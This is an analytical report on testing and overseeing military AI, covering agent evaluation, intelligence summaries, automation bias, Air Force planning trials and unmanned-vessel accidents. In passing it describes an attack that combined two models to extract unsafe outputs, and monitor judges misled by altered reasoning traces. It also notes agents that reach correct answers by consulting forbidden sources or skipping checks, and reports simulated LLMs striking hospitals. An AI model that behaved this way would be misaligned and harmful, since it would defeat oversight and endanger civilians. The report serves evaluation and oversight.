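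GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists authorised civilian posts by area, which add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The office has therefore regained some of the posts it lost. The letter from Warren's office, whose signatories want the cuts reversed, also cites GAO but gives 126 posts before the cut. The two pre-cut totals may count different things, but on either one the office lost well over half of its civilian posts within weeks.

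The number of programmes it oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Before the staff cut, there were about three programmes for each civilian post. With the shorter list, there were nearly six when staffing was lowest, and there are now nearly four. According to GAO, the changes streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

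Senator Warren's letter also quotes GAO's warning that weapons are more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". The reorganisation ended support from the contractor that managed the office's test data, and staff could not access the data for about two months.

GAO's figures cover all kinds of weapons, and GAO warned of greater risk but didn't count failures, so its evidence doesn't show that a faulty AI model reached the field because of the cuts. Comparing the number of faults that testers found before and after May 2025 wouldn't settle this either, since a smaller office would probably find fewer faults even if the weapons had become worse. A better measure would be how many faults troops discovered after fielding that an ordinary operational test would have caught.

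### Why agentic systems are harder to test

In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues note that the department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" in its announcement. If the agents run on language models, as such agents usually do, manual 5000.101 doesn't apply to them.

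A detector takes an image and returns a label, but an agent checking whether a launcher is still in place might search three databases, request a drone flight, ask a second agent to interpret the video and then recommend an attack. The next day it might reach the same answer through different steps. Testers have to judge all the steps, because an agent can give a correct answer after consulting a forbidden source or skipping a check.

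Richard and colleagues examined 26 documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed a dozen people from military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy. They asked what each practice assumes about the system under test and identified eight assumptions in four groups. They argue that agents weaken all eight.

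| Group | What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the system | They can sort its behaviour into classes and sample each class | Moving a repair unit and moving the unit that screens the main attack both count as "reassign a unit" |
| Specifying the system | They know what inputs it will receive | The agent chooses which databases to search |
| Specifying the system | Its connections stay the same | Someone adds a tool or another agent after certification |
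| Stability | Repeated trials sample one stable process | A small difference in an early step changes every later step |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory grows while its version number stays the same |
| Stability | Its goal stays the same | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation develops |
| Combining parts | Tested parts behave the same way together | Three agents produce sound plans that assume different dates |
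| Supervision | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | The agents work faster than the operator can follow |

The 3/*n* rule assumes independent trials of a stable system. If an agent remembers one trial during the next, 3,000 trials without a failure are not independent. Testers can erase its memory before each trial, but then they are testing an agent without the memories it will have in the field.

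Testing each step separately doesn't solve this. If every step of a 50-step task succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, the agent would complete about 61% of its tasks. In practice the steps affect each other. An agent may correct an early mistake, or it may build 40 further steps on it. Only trials of the whole task show which happens more often.

Testers also can't assume that a group of models is safe just because each model passed its own test. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker used two models that each complied with less than 3% of harmful requests. By using them together, the attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time. The experiment involved a deliberate attacker and no military system, so the 43% rate doesn't apply to Agent Network.

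### A change of watch

In one of the review's scenarios, an agent maintains a shared picture of the sea for a group of ships. It decides which sensors to consult and keeps its memory when one officer hands over to the next. The details that follow are invented to make the difficulty easier to see.

At 02:10 the radar detects a small vessel moving at 8 knots. The agent finds that vessels in this area at this speed are usually fishing boats, so it stores the label "fishing boat". At 04:00 a new officer takes over and sees the label on the map. Nobody has seen the vessel, but the screen shows the agent's guess the same way as a sensor observation. Because the agent has already labelled this vessel, it sends the only available drone elsewhere, and no new image arrives to correct the label.

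The model, software and settings are the same as on the day of certification, so nothing triggers a new test. The crews could freeze the agent's memory to restore the system that testers examined. But the agent could then no longer pass a current picture from one watch to the next, which is what the crews wanted it for.

Testers cannot support a broad claim here, such as "the picture is reliable". Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims that testers could support if the necessary methods mature. Three of them concern stability and apply directly to this case.

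Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation by running the agent many times. They might start it 50 times from the same memory and find that it sends the drone to check the vessel in 46 runs. If a copy with two weeks of accumulated memory does so in only 20 of 50 runs, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. The fleet could also keep a frozen copy of the certified system, feed it a sample of the live data and check whether its behaviour diverges from the fielded system's.

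Testers must also be able to find the cause. They could delete the "fishing boat" entry and see whether the agent now sends the drone, but this works only if the software recorded each memory's source when storing it. Richard and colleagues report that deployed systems seldom do this.

Finally, a correction has to reach everything that depended on the wrong label, including summaries that other agents have copied. If the vessel is 10 nautical miles away and still moving at 8 knots, the crew has 75 minutes for this to happen. Testers can plant a false label, correct it and measure how long the last copy remains in the system.

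Of the other seven claims, three concern what the agent may do. Its role has to be limited, testers have to recognise a bad route even when the answer looks right, and software has to check dangerous actions against fixed rules before the agent takes them. The remaining four concern groups of agents: whether evidence about single agents still holds for the group, and whether testers can observe messages between agents, trace a failure to its origin, and detect new behaviour in the group. Richard and colleagues make no claims about supervision, because those require experiments with people.

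Some of the proposed methods are unreliable. A second language model can judge an agent's route, which saves a lot of human labour. But Richard and colleagues cite one study in which no judge did well on every type of task. In another study they cite, changing only an agent's written reasoning, not its actions, raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. They would use such judges to sort cases for closer review, not to certify a system.

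The review uses public documents, so a classified programme may already have solved some of these problems. Its interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts. More importantly, the researchers ran no experiment. They inferred from descriptions of agents and tests that the assumptions would fail, and most of the literature they used predates deployed agents. Their reasoning about memory is convincing because it follows from how such agents work, but it is unknown how often the problem would mislead an officer at sea. Running the same exercise with a fresh agent and with one that has been at sea for two weeks would give a first estimate.

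### Are approvals the obstacle?

Many people who build military software complain instead that approval takes too long. Software needs formal permission, called an authority to operate, before it can run on a military network. If this takes 18 months and the developers finish a new version every week, the approved version is 78 versions old by the time troops receive it. Delay can also lead to deaths, for example if the old version misidentifies a bus as a launcher and the newer one would have recognised it.

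The war in Ukraine gives this complaint some support. Sofia and colleagues conclude from it that rapid software changes can affect battlefield results within months. An 18-month approval would be too slow for that. Hegseth's memo on the test office also relies on the argument that speed matters.

The usual reply is that skipping a test doesn't remove the fault, so troops find it later, when it does more harm. Suppose a fault affects one target in 200. A test with 600 independent trials has about a 95% chance of triggering it. The fault would probably appear on the first day of use at the Iran war's rate of about 340 targets a day. But someone would have to notice it, and a wrong target is much harder to recognise after a strike than in a test where the correct answer is known.

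Neither argument holds in every case. Imagine that a new version would prevent five mistaken identifications a month, so delaying it two months for a test would allow ten. Without the test, there is a 10% chance that an undetected fault will cause 200 mistakes before anyone fixes it, or 20 on average. If the test would reliably find the fault, waiting is better. If the chance of such a fault is only 2%, the average falls to four, and the force should release the version at once. Small, reversible updates should therefore get much shorter tests than a new model that nominates targets.

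The complaint also tends to merge two kinds of approval. An authority to operate mainly concerns whether software is secure enough for the network, and a secure system can still label buses as launchers. Slow security reviews justify hiring more reviewers or automating their checks, but not dropping operational tests. A letter from Senator Warren's office quotes a GAO concern that the services may be using faster acquisition routes to avoid such tests. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 projects on one of these routes were on the test office's list.

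Testing earlier can reduce the conflict. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends testing how people and machines work together during development, to avoid costly rework. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, says in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) that good testing also helps operators learn what a system can and can't do. If so, dropping a test to save time may mean the crew has to learn this during the first attack.

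Forces could also approve a range of changes in advance. Richard and colleagues cite change plans of this kind for medical devices, as well as continuous authorisation, in which a system keeps its permission as long as it keeps passing checks. Sofia and colleagues aim to demonstrate step-by-step certification for defence software between 2027 and 2029.

In a simple version of such a plan, a new map colour could go out the same day. A retrained detector would first have to pass a test on the secret images and a short crew trial. An agent that gains access to the gun network would need a full operational test. Developers would have an incentive to describe every change as minor, so the plan would work only if an independent office had enough staff to check their descriptions.

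## Experiments on intelligence summaries and on people who use AI advice

The Pentagon's test manual for AI doesn't cover language models, although staffs already use them to summarise intelligence. Testing the model alone also can't show whether an officer will notice its mistakes. That depends on what the software shows the officer, and a summary can hide a good deal. Researchers and the US Air Force have begun to study how people handle such mistakes by giving them advice from software and recording what they do with it.

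### How a summary loses a caveat

Suppose an officer wants to know whether anyone is in the building beside the launcher, and the intelligence database holds two relevant reports. The June report reads, "A driver says the warehouse north of the road is empty. One source, unconfirmed." The August report reads, "Families from the flooded district have moved into commercial premises north of the road."

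The officer types, "Is the warehouse beside the launcher empty?" The database is too long for a language model to read, so the software has already cut every report into short passages, and it retrieves those that resemble the question. If a cut falls between the driver's statement and the caveat "One source, unconfirmed", the caveat becomes a separate passage. The search doesn't retrieve it because it doesn't resemble a question about warehouses.

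Next, the software ranks the passages it found and keeps perhaps the best five. The driver's sentence comes first because it contains both "warehouse" and "empty", while the August report comes ninth because it contains neither word. Good search software also compares meanings, so it might rank the August report higher, but not necessarily in the top five.

The model then drafts its answer: "The warehouse is empty." The software attaches a genuine citation to the June report. An officer who opens the full report will see the caveat. If the link opens only the retrieved passage, even a careful officer will find a sentence that fully supports the summary.

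The language model received neither the caveat nor the August report, so a better model would not have helped. Attaching the source rating to every passage would have preserved the caveat. A better model would have been the right remedy if the original model had received the caveat and dropped it to keep the answer short.

The mistake can also spread if the staff save the summary in the same database. The next search will then find two documents that describe the warehouse as empty, and the newer one has no caveat. Another officer may think the two documents confirm each other, although the driver is still the only source.

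People often call all such errors hallucinations, but they differ in how a reader could discover them.

| Error | Example | How a reader could discover it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "Drone images confirm that the warehouse is empty" | Open the cited report, which mentions no images |
| Omission | No word about the families | Search for reports that the summary doesn't cite |
| Lost uncertainty | "The warehouse is empty" | Read the whole cited report, including the source rating |

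Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for the written work of American intelligence analysts. It requires them to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain how uncertain their main judgments are, separate reported information from their own assumptions, and consider alternatives. The directive also distinguishes likelihood from confidence, so an analyst may judge that a building is probably empty but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on one driver.

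An answer in the spirit of the directive would be "One unconfirmed source said in June that the warehouse was empty, but a report from August suggests that families may since have moved in." That is six times as long as "The warehouse is empty", and developers who reward short answers will push a model towards the shorter one. An officer who queries the software directly may also bypass the analysts whose job is to apply the directive.

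Accuracy tests can easily miss omissions and dropped caveats. Suppose that, of 100 summaries, 2 contain an invention, 15 others omit an important report and another 20 drop a caveat. A developer who counts only inventions can report 98% accuracy, but only 63 of the summaries are sound. A better test would plant caveats and contradictory reports in the source material and count how many appear in the summaries.

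In September 2025 the Air Force tested software that drafted battle plans. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the organisers monitored the output and saw no hallucinations. But the conditions were favourable. *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that the software worked from a briefing pack of about 20 pages, and notes that confining a model to a clearly defined dataset that people have checked is a well-known way to prevent hallucinations. An intelligence database is far larger and full of reports that contradict each other. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, also warned that language models may not know military jargon and acronyms. The organisers' report of no hallucinations doesn't tell us how often the software left out something important.

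### Who follows wrong advice?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examines when people let software change their minds. The study surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They practised on five aircraft with feedback, then classified ten more that were partly hidden, with seven or ten seconds for each.

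After answering, participants usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the recommendation was correct. Besides the resulting eight conditions, there was a ninth in which participants received no advice and had to keep their first answer.

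Participants with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice in an estimated 20% of cases. The estimate was 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

Few participants were at the top end of that curve. Three quarters scored below about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 AI-background scale, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions correctly. A bigger problem is that changing an answer to follow correct advice isn't automation bias. Participants had classified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing risks little by following an adviser.

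In a later experiment, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) examined correct and incorrect advice separately. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

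When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of trials and the civilians in 18.2%. These estimates are adjusted for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. The cadets' figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 12.1%, because they made only 20 such switches. Kahn and colleagues also report lower rates, 3.9% and 9.0%, but those appear to be shares of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong.

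Military education may explain the difference. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were more worried about its dangers, though they also found it more exciting. But the civilians were all surveyed in 2022, before ChatGPT became popular, and the cadets in 2025. No statistical adjustment can therefore separate the effect of West Point from the effect of the three years between the surveys. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding of AI changed little in that time. They could check this cheaply by repeating the survey with civilians now.

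The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it might be outside the experiment. But the "extensively tested" adviser in the experiment was wrong as often as the other one, so the description did not help the cadets judge whether to believe it. Trusting a system because it has been tested could also mislead a crew who know that their detector passed its test but not that an update has changed it since.

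People can also reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew, in their account, overrode a combat system that had correctly identified an airliner. Cox describes mixed-up track numbers, which would make the error partly a data fault. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, both cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials.

That figure is probably much too high, however. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials suggests that they included others. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice, and the paper counts 516. The advice should have contradicted the cadet's first answer in only about half of those. If the rest are included, a cadet who was right from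 the start and kept the answer counts as rejecting correct advice.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

In the Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments, companies spend about two weeks building planning software alongside military crews, and the Air Force compares the results with what crews produce unaided. After the first round, in April 2025, Colonel Christopher Cannon claimed dramatically shorter decision times and better decisions, according to AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*.

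The second round took place that summer in Las Vegas, with six company teams and one military team. Their software had to choose a weapon for a target that somebody had already identified. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports recommendations in under ten seconds and accuracy "on par with human performance". According to Major General Robert Claude in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software produced ten options in roughly eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's options would not have worked, for example because it chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

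Seven teams also took part in the third round, in September, with crews from the United States, Canada and Britain. This time, the software had to plan whole courses of action, such as an air strike or the rerouting of aircraft whose base had been damaged.

| | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose a weapon for a known target | Plan a course of action |
| Time, software | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
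| Time, people alone | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Workable options, software | On par with people; 70% for one tool | 97% for the best tool |
| Workable options, people alone | On par with the software | 48% |

The third round was much harder on the people, so the table does not by itself show that planning software went from matching people to doing twice as well in two months. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training, given them an hour and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Unlike the software, people forgot or misremembered details from the briefing pack.

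The tool that scored 97% also had help from its developers, who had put all the data into a uniform format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative parts of the briefing into a form the software could use. So the best result came from a good model with unusually well-prepared data, and nobody tested the same model on unprepared data. In a real headquarters, someone would have to repeat the preparation every time the data changed.

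Two other differences make the rounds hard to compare. The 97% figure is for the best tool, while the 48% figure is for human plans in general, and the best of several tools will usually beat the average partly through luck. Weather, which had led the software into error in the summer, was not fully part of the third simulation. Henley explains that staff added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. The software may therefore have had less opportunity to repeat its mistake with the infrared weapon. Some of the improvement was probably real, since many of the companies returned with experience from the earlier round.

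The Air Force itself judged which plans were workable. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that at an earlier experiment, members of the organising team also assessed the software for speed, correctness and completeness. These judges know the subject, but they also want the programme to succeed. A fairer comparison would use outside judges who aren't told which plans came from software.

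For the rest of the mission thread, the number of options may matter as much as their quality. In the second round, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 options per problem would fail. A crew that spent ten seconds on each option would need 50 minutes to look through all 300, longer than it took to make a plan by hand. The software therefore has to rank its options, and the ranking has to be tested separately.

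Ohlund considers none of the third-round tools ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model. If all 13 took equally long, doing this one instantly would save less than 8% of the planning time.

The Air Force held a larger experiment in May 2026. Two months later, Ohlund said the analysis was still under way but that early trends again showed much faster decisions, according to *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026). Speed is the easiest thing to measure here, but it would be more useful to know how many of the software's unworkable plans the crews accepted.

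### How many errors remain

That number is one half of a simple formula for the errors that survive review:

remaining error rate = model error rate × share of its errors that reviewers miss

If a model mislabels 4% of 1,000 targets and reviewers miss 10% of its mistakes, the reviewers receive 40 wrong labels and miss 4. The table shows how many they miss when they have less time. The miss rates are invented, and the same calculation applies to plans and summaries.

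| Review time per target | Share of errors missed | Errors left, model wrong 4% of the time | Errors left, model wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 10% | 4 | 2 |
| 5 minutes | 25% | 10 | 5 |
| 1 minute | 60% | 24 | 12 |

The better model with one-minute reviews leaves 12 errors, six times as many as the worse model with 20-minute reviews. A force that buys a more accurate model and then cuts review time because reviewers are overloaded can end up with more errors than before.

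It is unknown how steeply the miss rate climbs. In the nine-country survey, the harder rounds raised the share of people who switched after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points. But those rounds both changed the time limit and hid more of the aircraft, so the survey can't isolate the effect of time. Following the adviser was also reasonable when a participant couldn't see a decisive feature.

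Putting the cadets' 8.3% into the formula would probably understate how many errors real reviewers miss. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, while an officer who reviews a nominated target usually sees the model's label first. The 8.3% also counts only cadets who changed their minds. It leaves out those who had independently made the same mistake as the AI, even though that error would also have got through.

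The AI in the experiment was also wrong unusually often, in about half the trials. A reviewer who sees only one wrong label in 50 has less reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when software is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving the model can therefore make its reviewers worse at catching its errors, so the two halves of the formula are not independent.

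*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a commentary for the US Army War College, relays a stronger claim by John Zerilli and colleagues that systems more prone to failure are typically safer, because people watch them more closely. By the formula, this is true only if the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls. If reviewers miss 10% of the errors of a model that is wrong 4% of the time, they would have to miss more than 20% of the errors of a model that is wrong 2% of the time before the more accurate model became the more dangerous one. This could happen with a bored operator at the end of a night watch, but I would not expect it of every system.

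The formula leaves out the correct labels that reviewers reject. If they reject 5% of the 960 correct labels in the example, the force loses 48 valid targets. A reviewer can bring remaining errors down to zero by rejecting every label, so any test has to report both the remaining errors and the number of correct labels rejected.

### Models without a staff

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025), a benchmark with no reviewers, ran 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, a single model played six countries for 14 turns. Every turn, each country could choose up to three of 30 actions, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes on military, dual-use or civilian targets.

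All three models attacked civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps. Llama did so at least once in 66.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in 16.7%. On average, Llama chose 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Drinkall also assigned each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on past attacks. The average number of expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

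A program that chose actions at random would order about 42 civilian strikes per simulation, which gives a baseline for these counts. Six countries with three actions in each of 14 turns can take 252 actions, and five of the 30 possible actions are civilian strikes. The models avoided such strikes most of the time, but not nearly often enough for software that chooses targets on its own.

Half the available actions were strikes, and Drinkall acknowledges that this may have encouraged aggression. There is no human baseline, so the results can't show whether a group of officers playing the same game would have done better. The rising harm could come from the models or from the set-up, in which six copies of one model retaliate against each other.

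The largest gap between this experiment and a real mission thread is the lack of human staff. The models played governments with full authority, and no analyst, lawyer or commander could question or refuse a target. An officer would surely reject most proposals to bomb a target called "civilian hospital". In terms of the formula, Drinkall estimates something like the model error rate and leaves the miss rate at 100%.

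The benchmark also gave the models correct labels, so it tests what they choose when a target is labelled as civilian. A model that never picks a target with that label could still recommend attacking an apartment building that a database lists as a disused warehouse. A follow-up could test both situations by giving some civilian sites outdated military labels, putting the models' proposals in front of a real targeting staff and counting how many strikes the staff approve.

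Even so, the benchmark is useful for choosing between models. Llama ordered significantly more civilian strikes than Gemini under identical rules, and a buyer who looked only at general capability scores might not have noticed. Newer models have since replaced all three, so a buyer would have to run the benchmark again.

### Can anyone measure the reliability of a plan?

Pfaff thinks that measures of reliability suit software that classifies vehicles or summarises reports, because somebody can check the output. He argues that they help least with plans, predictions and judgments of the enemy's intent, because a plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed despite resting on a false pattern in the data. He borrows the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which have none.

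Pfaff wants commanders to ask whether the whole system of people, software and data fits its environment, instead of whether a model is reliable. They would check whether the system presents the relevant information clearly and produces plausible explanations, and whether the staff revises those explanations when events contradict them. They would repeat these checks in every decision cycle and watch for drift.

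DASH partly tests his argument. Whether an infrared-guided weapon will work through cloud is a puzzle within a plan, and so are questions of fuel, range and timing. The Air Force could therefore judge, without fighting a war, whether a plan was workable. Reliability measures work well for this part of planning, and they caught mistakes that would have mattered.

They can't show which of ten workable plans is best, and Pfaff's argument is stronger on this point. A tool could score 97% for producing workable plans whether the plan it ranked first was excellent or merely workable. The Air Force could play each plan 50 times against an opposing team, but the ranking would depend on how well that team imitated the enemy.

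Pfaff's claim seems too broad for predictions. Nobody can tell from one case whether a 70% forecast was good, but over many cases testers can check forecasts the same way they check a detector's confidence scores. They can also score each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If software gives a 70% chance that a launcher will move within the hour, the score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if it moves and 0.49 if it stays. Lower scores are better, and with scores from several hundred launchers, testers could tell useful software from useless software. The method fails for rare questions, such as whether an enemy government will surrender, because there are too few cases and the software may change between them.

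Summaries, which he counts among the easy cases, also pose a problem for his argument. Checking a summary for invented claims is easy, but deciding whether it left out something important requires a judgment about what the commander needed to know, which can be as open to dispute as the choice of a plan. In the warehouse example, the August report mattered only because someone was about to attack the launcher next door.

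Pfaff supports his idea of fit with theory rather than an experiment, but it could be tested. Several staffs could plan against the same enemy using different software. Halfway through the exercise, the enemy would change its aim, and the organisers would record how long each staff kept working from the old assumption. If the staffs with the most accurate software adapted fastest, a commander could learn most of what matters from ordinary reliability scores. If accuracy made no difference, or those with the most accurate software adapted slowest, Pfaff would have a strong case.

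## Field trials of unmanned vehicles and command networks

The Air Force's planning experiments took place indoors. In a field trial, a vehicle or headquarters also has to cope with waves, heat, distance and poor radio reception. Trials since 2025 have exposed serious faults under these conditions. Judging by public accounts, few of the faults had much to do with model accuracy.

### What an unmanned boat decides for itself

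On a hypothetical unmanned patrol boat, perception software turns radar returns and camera images into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. Navigation software works out where the boat is and plots a route around the objects. Mission software selects the next action, such as searching an area or following a vessel, and a simpler controller turns commands such as "steer east at 30 knots" into rudder angles and engine power. A radio link carries video to an operator, who sends back tasks, limits and, if necessary, a stop command.

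If the link fails, every decision falls to the software on board or to settings that someone chose before launch. A typical division looks like this:

| Part | With a working link | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Labels objects, and the operator can correct a label | Labels objects, and nobody corrects them |
| Navigation | Chooses a route within limits that the operator can change | Chooses a route within the last limits it received |
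| Mission software | Carries out the operator's tasks | Follows a lost-link instruction loaded before launch |
| Vehicle controller | Sets rudder and engine power | Does the same |
| Operator station | Changes tasks and approves actions | Decides nothing and shows an old position |
| Stop command | Stops the boat when the operator sends it | Works only if something on board can trigger it |

The software must first confirm that the link is down, because silence may only mean that the operator has no new orders. The station therefore sends a short signal, called a heartbeat, perhaps every second. If none arrives for five seconds, the software treats the link as lost. By then the boat has travelled another 77 metres. A shorter wait would reduce that distance, but brief interruptions would trigger the lost-link instruction more often.

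An unmanned boat that loses its link follows a preset instruction, which might be to stop, circle, go home or carry on. Stopping is sensible in an empty sea but dangerous when another boat is close behind, and an aircraft can't stop at all. Carrying on means acting on old data and permissions. If the software is also allowed to choose what to attack, the boat counts as an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. Armed forces have good reason to keep these settings secret, because an enemy who knew that a boat goes home when it loses its link could send it home by jamming the link.

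The stop command needs its own path to the engine. If it passes through the mission software, it fails when that software freezes, which is when the operator is most likely to need it. A separate receiver that cuts the power directly avoids this problem, but the radio signal still has to arrive. If jamming leaves each attempt a 10% chance of getting through, independently of the others, ten attempts have a 65% chance of stopping the boat and 30 attempts have a 96% chance. At one attempt a second, the boat could cover 460 metres before the thirtieth. Under steady jamming, the attempts would tend to fail together, so the odds would be worse.

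Engineers can reverse the design so that the engine runs only while heartbeat signals arrive. Jamming then stops the boat instead of preventing anyone from stopping it. This is safer on a test range, but in a war an enemy could use jamming to halt the boat.

### Two accidents with drone boats

In July 2025, an unmanned boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second unmanned boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed into the water. According to Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report, the boats came from rival builders, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the first boat adrift and the second approaching at high speed and hitting a wave.

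A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error together caused both accidents, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the causes, so this explanation relies on one unnamed source.

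The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, according to two people familiar with the matter. L3Harris supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. The timing suggests that officials suspected the software, but the pause doesn't establish that it was at fault. The company said it stood behind the product's "safety, integrity and capability". A Pentagon spokesperson described the trials as part of a "competitive and iterative approach".

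A communication breakdown could make a towed boat accelerate in several ways. For example, the external software might send "half power" and then lose contact with the boat's computer. If that computer stores the command and carries it out when contact returns, the engine will start while the crew believes it is off. Nobody has said that this happened off California. If it did, making commands expire after two seconds would have prevented the accident, but using a better perception model would not have.

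The collision is harder to judge. A model that recognised the stalled boat sooner might have given the second boat time to turn. But if the software had already detected the obstacle and the warning never reached the steering system, better detection would not have helped. The boats' logs should show which happened if they recorded both the detection and the steering commands.

In April, the Navy's procurement office for unmanned vessels had called a demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's boats "a major step forward". The accidents that soon followed suggest that the demonstration had not covered enough of what could go wrong. Reuters does not report how many hours the boats ran without trouble, so we can't calculate a failure rate from its account.

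The US Navy also chose a difficult goal. It wants boats that move in swarms without human command and cost up to a few million dollars each. Ukraine's sea drones, which have held off Russia's Black Sea Fleet, cost about $250,000 each and mostly run by remote control. Remote control needs a working link throughout, but it leaves fewer decisions to software and requires fewer connections between programs, which can fail.

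### Two layers of software in one aircraft

Aircraft trials in 2026 are a useful comparison because the US Air Force has split the aircraft's software in two. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics built one prototype, the YFQ-42A, and Anduril built the other, the YFQ-44A.

In each aircraft, flight-control software moves the control surfaces, holds the speed and blocks turns that would overstress the airframe. Mission-autonomy software determines where the aircraft goes and what it does there. The two exchange data under a common set of rules called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture. The flight-control software can carry out a command such as "turn to heading 090" from any company's mission software, as long as the command is in the agreed form.

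The Air Force can therefore replace one supplier's mission software without redesigning the aircraft. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the acquisition portfolio, said the first integrations proved that the service was "not locked into a single solution or a single vendor", according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026). The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why a buyer might want to be able to switch suppliers, though switching is simpler when engineers have planned for it from the start.

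In February 2026, the YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours with mission software from Collins Aerospace. Taylor reports in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* that the autonomy mode was switched on from a ground console and that an operator then sent mission-level commands. Later that month, Anduril and Shield AI announced a more direct test of replacing one autonomy program with another. The YFQ-44A flew to a set point and carried out a list of tasks under Shield AI's program, Hivemind, then switched in mid-air to Anduril's program, Lattice, and repeated the test points, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs During Single* (2026).

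This is good evidence that the connection works, but weaker evidence about the quality of either program, because the accounts come from the companies and include no scores.

Two programs that share a connection can still behave differently. Both might accept the order "patrol this area", but one might turn back with 30% of its fuel left and the other with 15%. A pilot used to the first could misjudge how long the second will stay on patrol. Switching between them may take seconds, but it requires new trials, just as an update does.

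On 6 April, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

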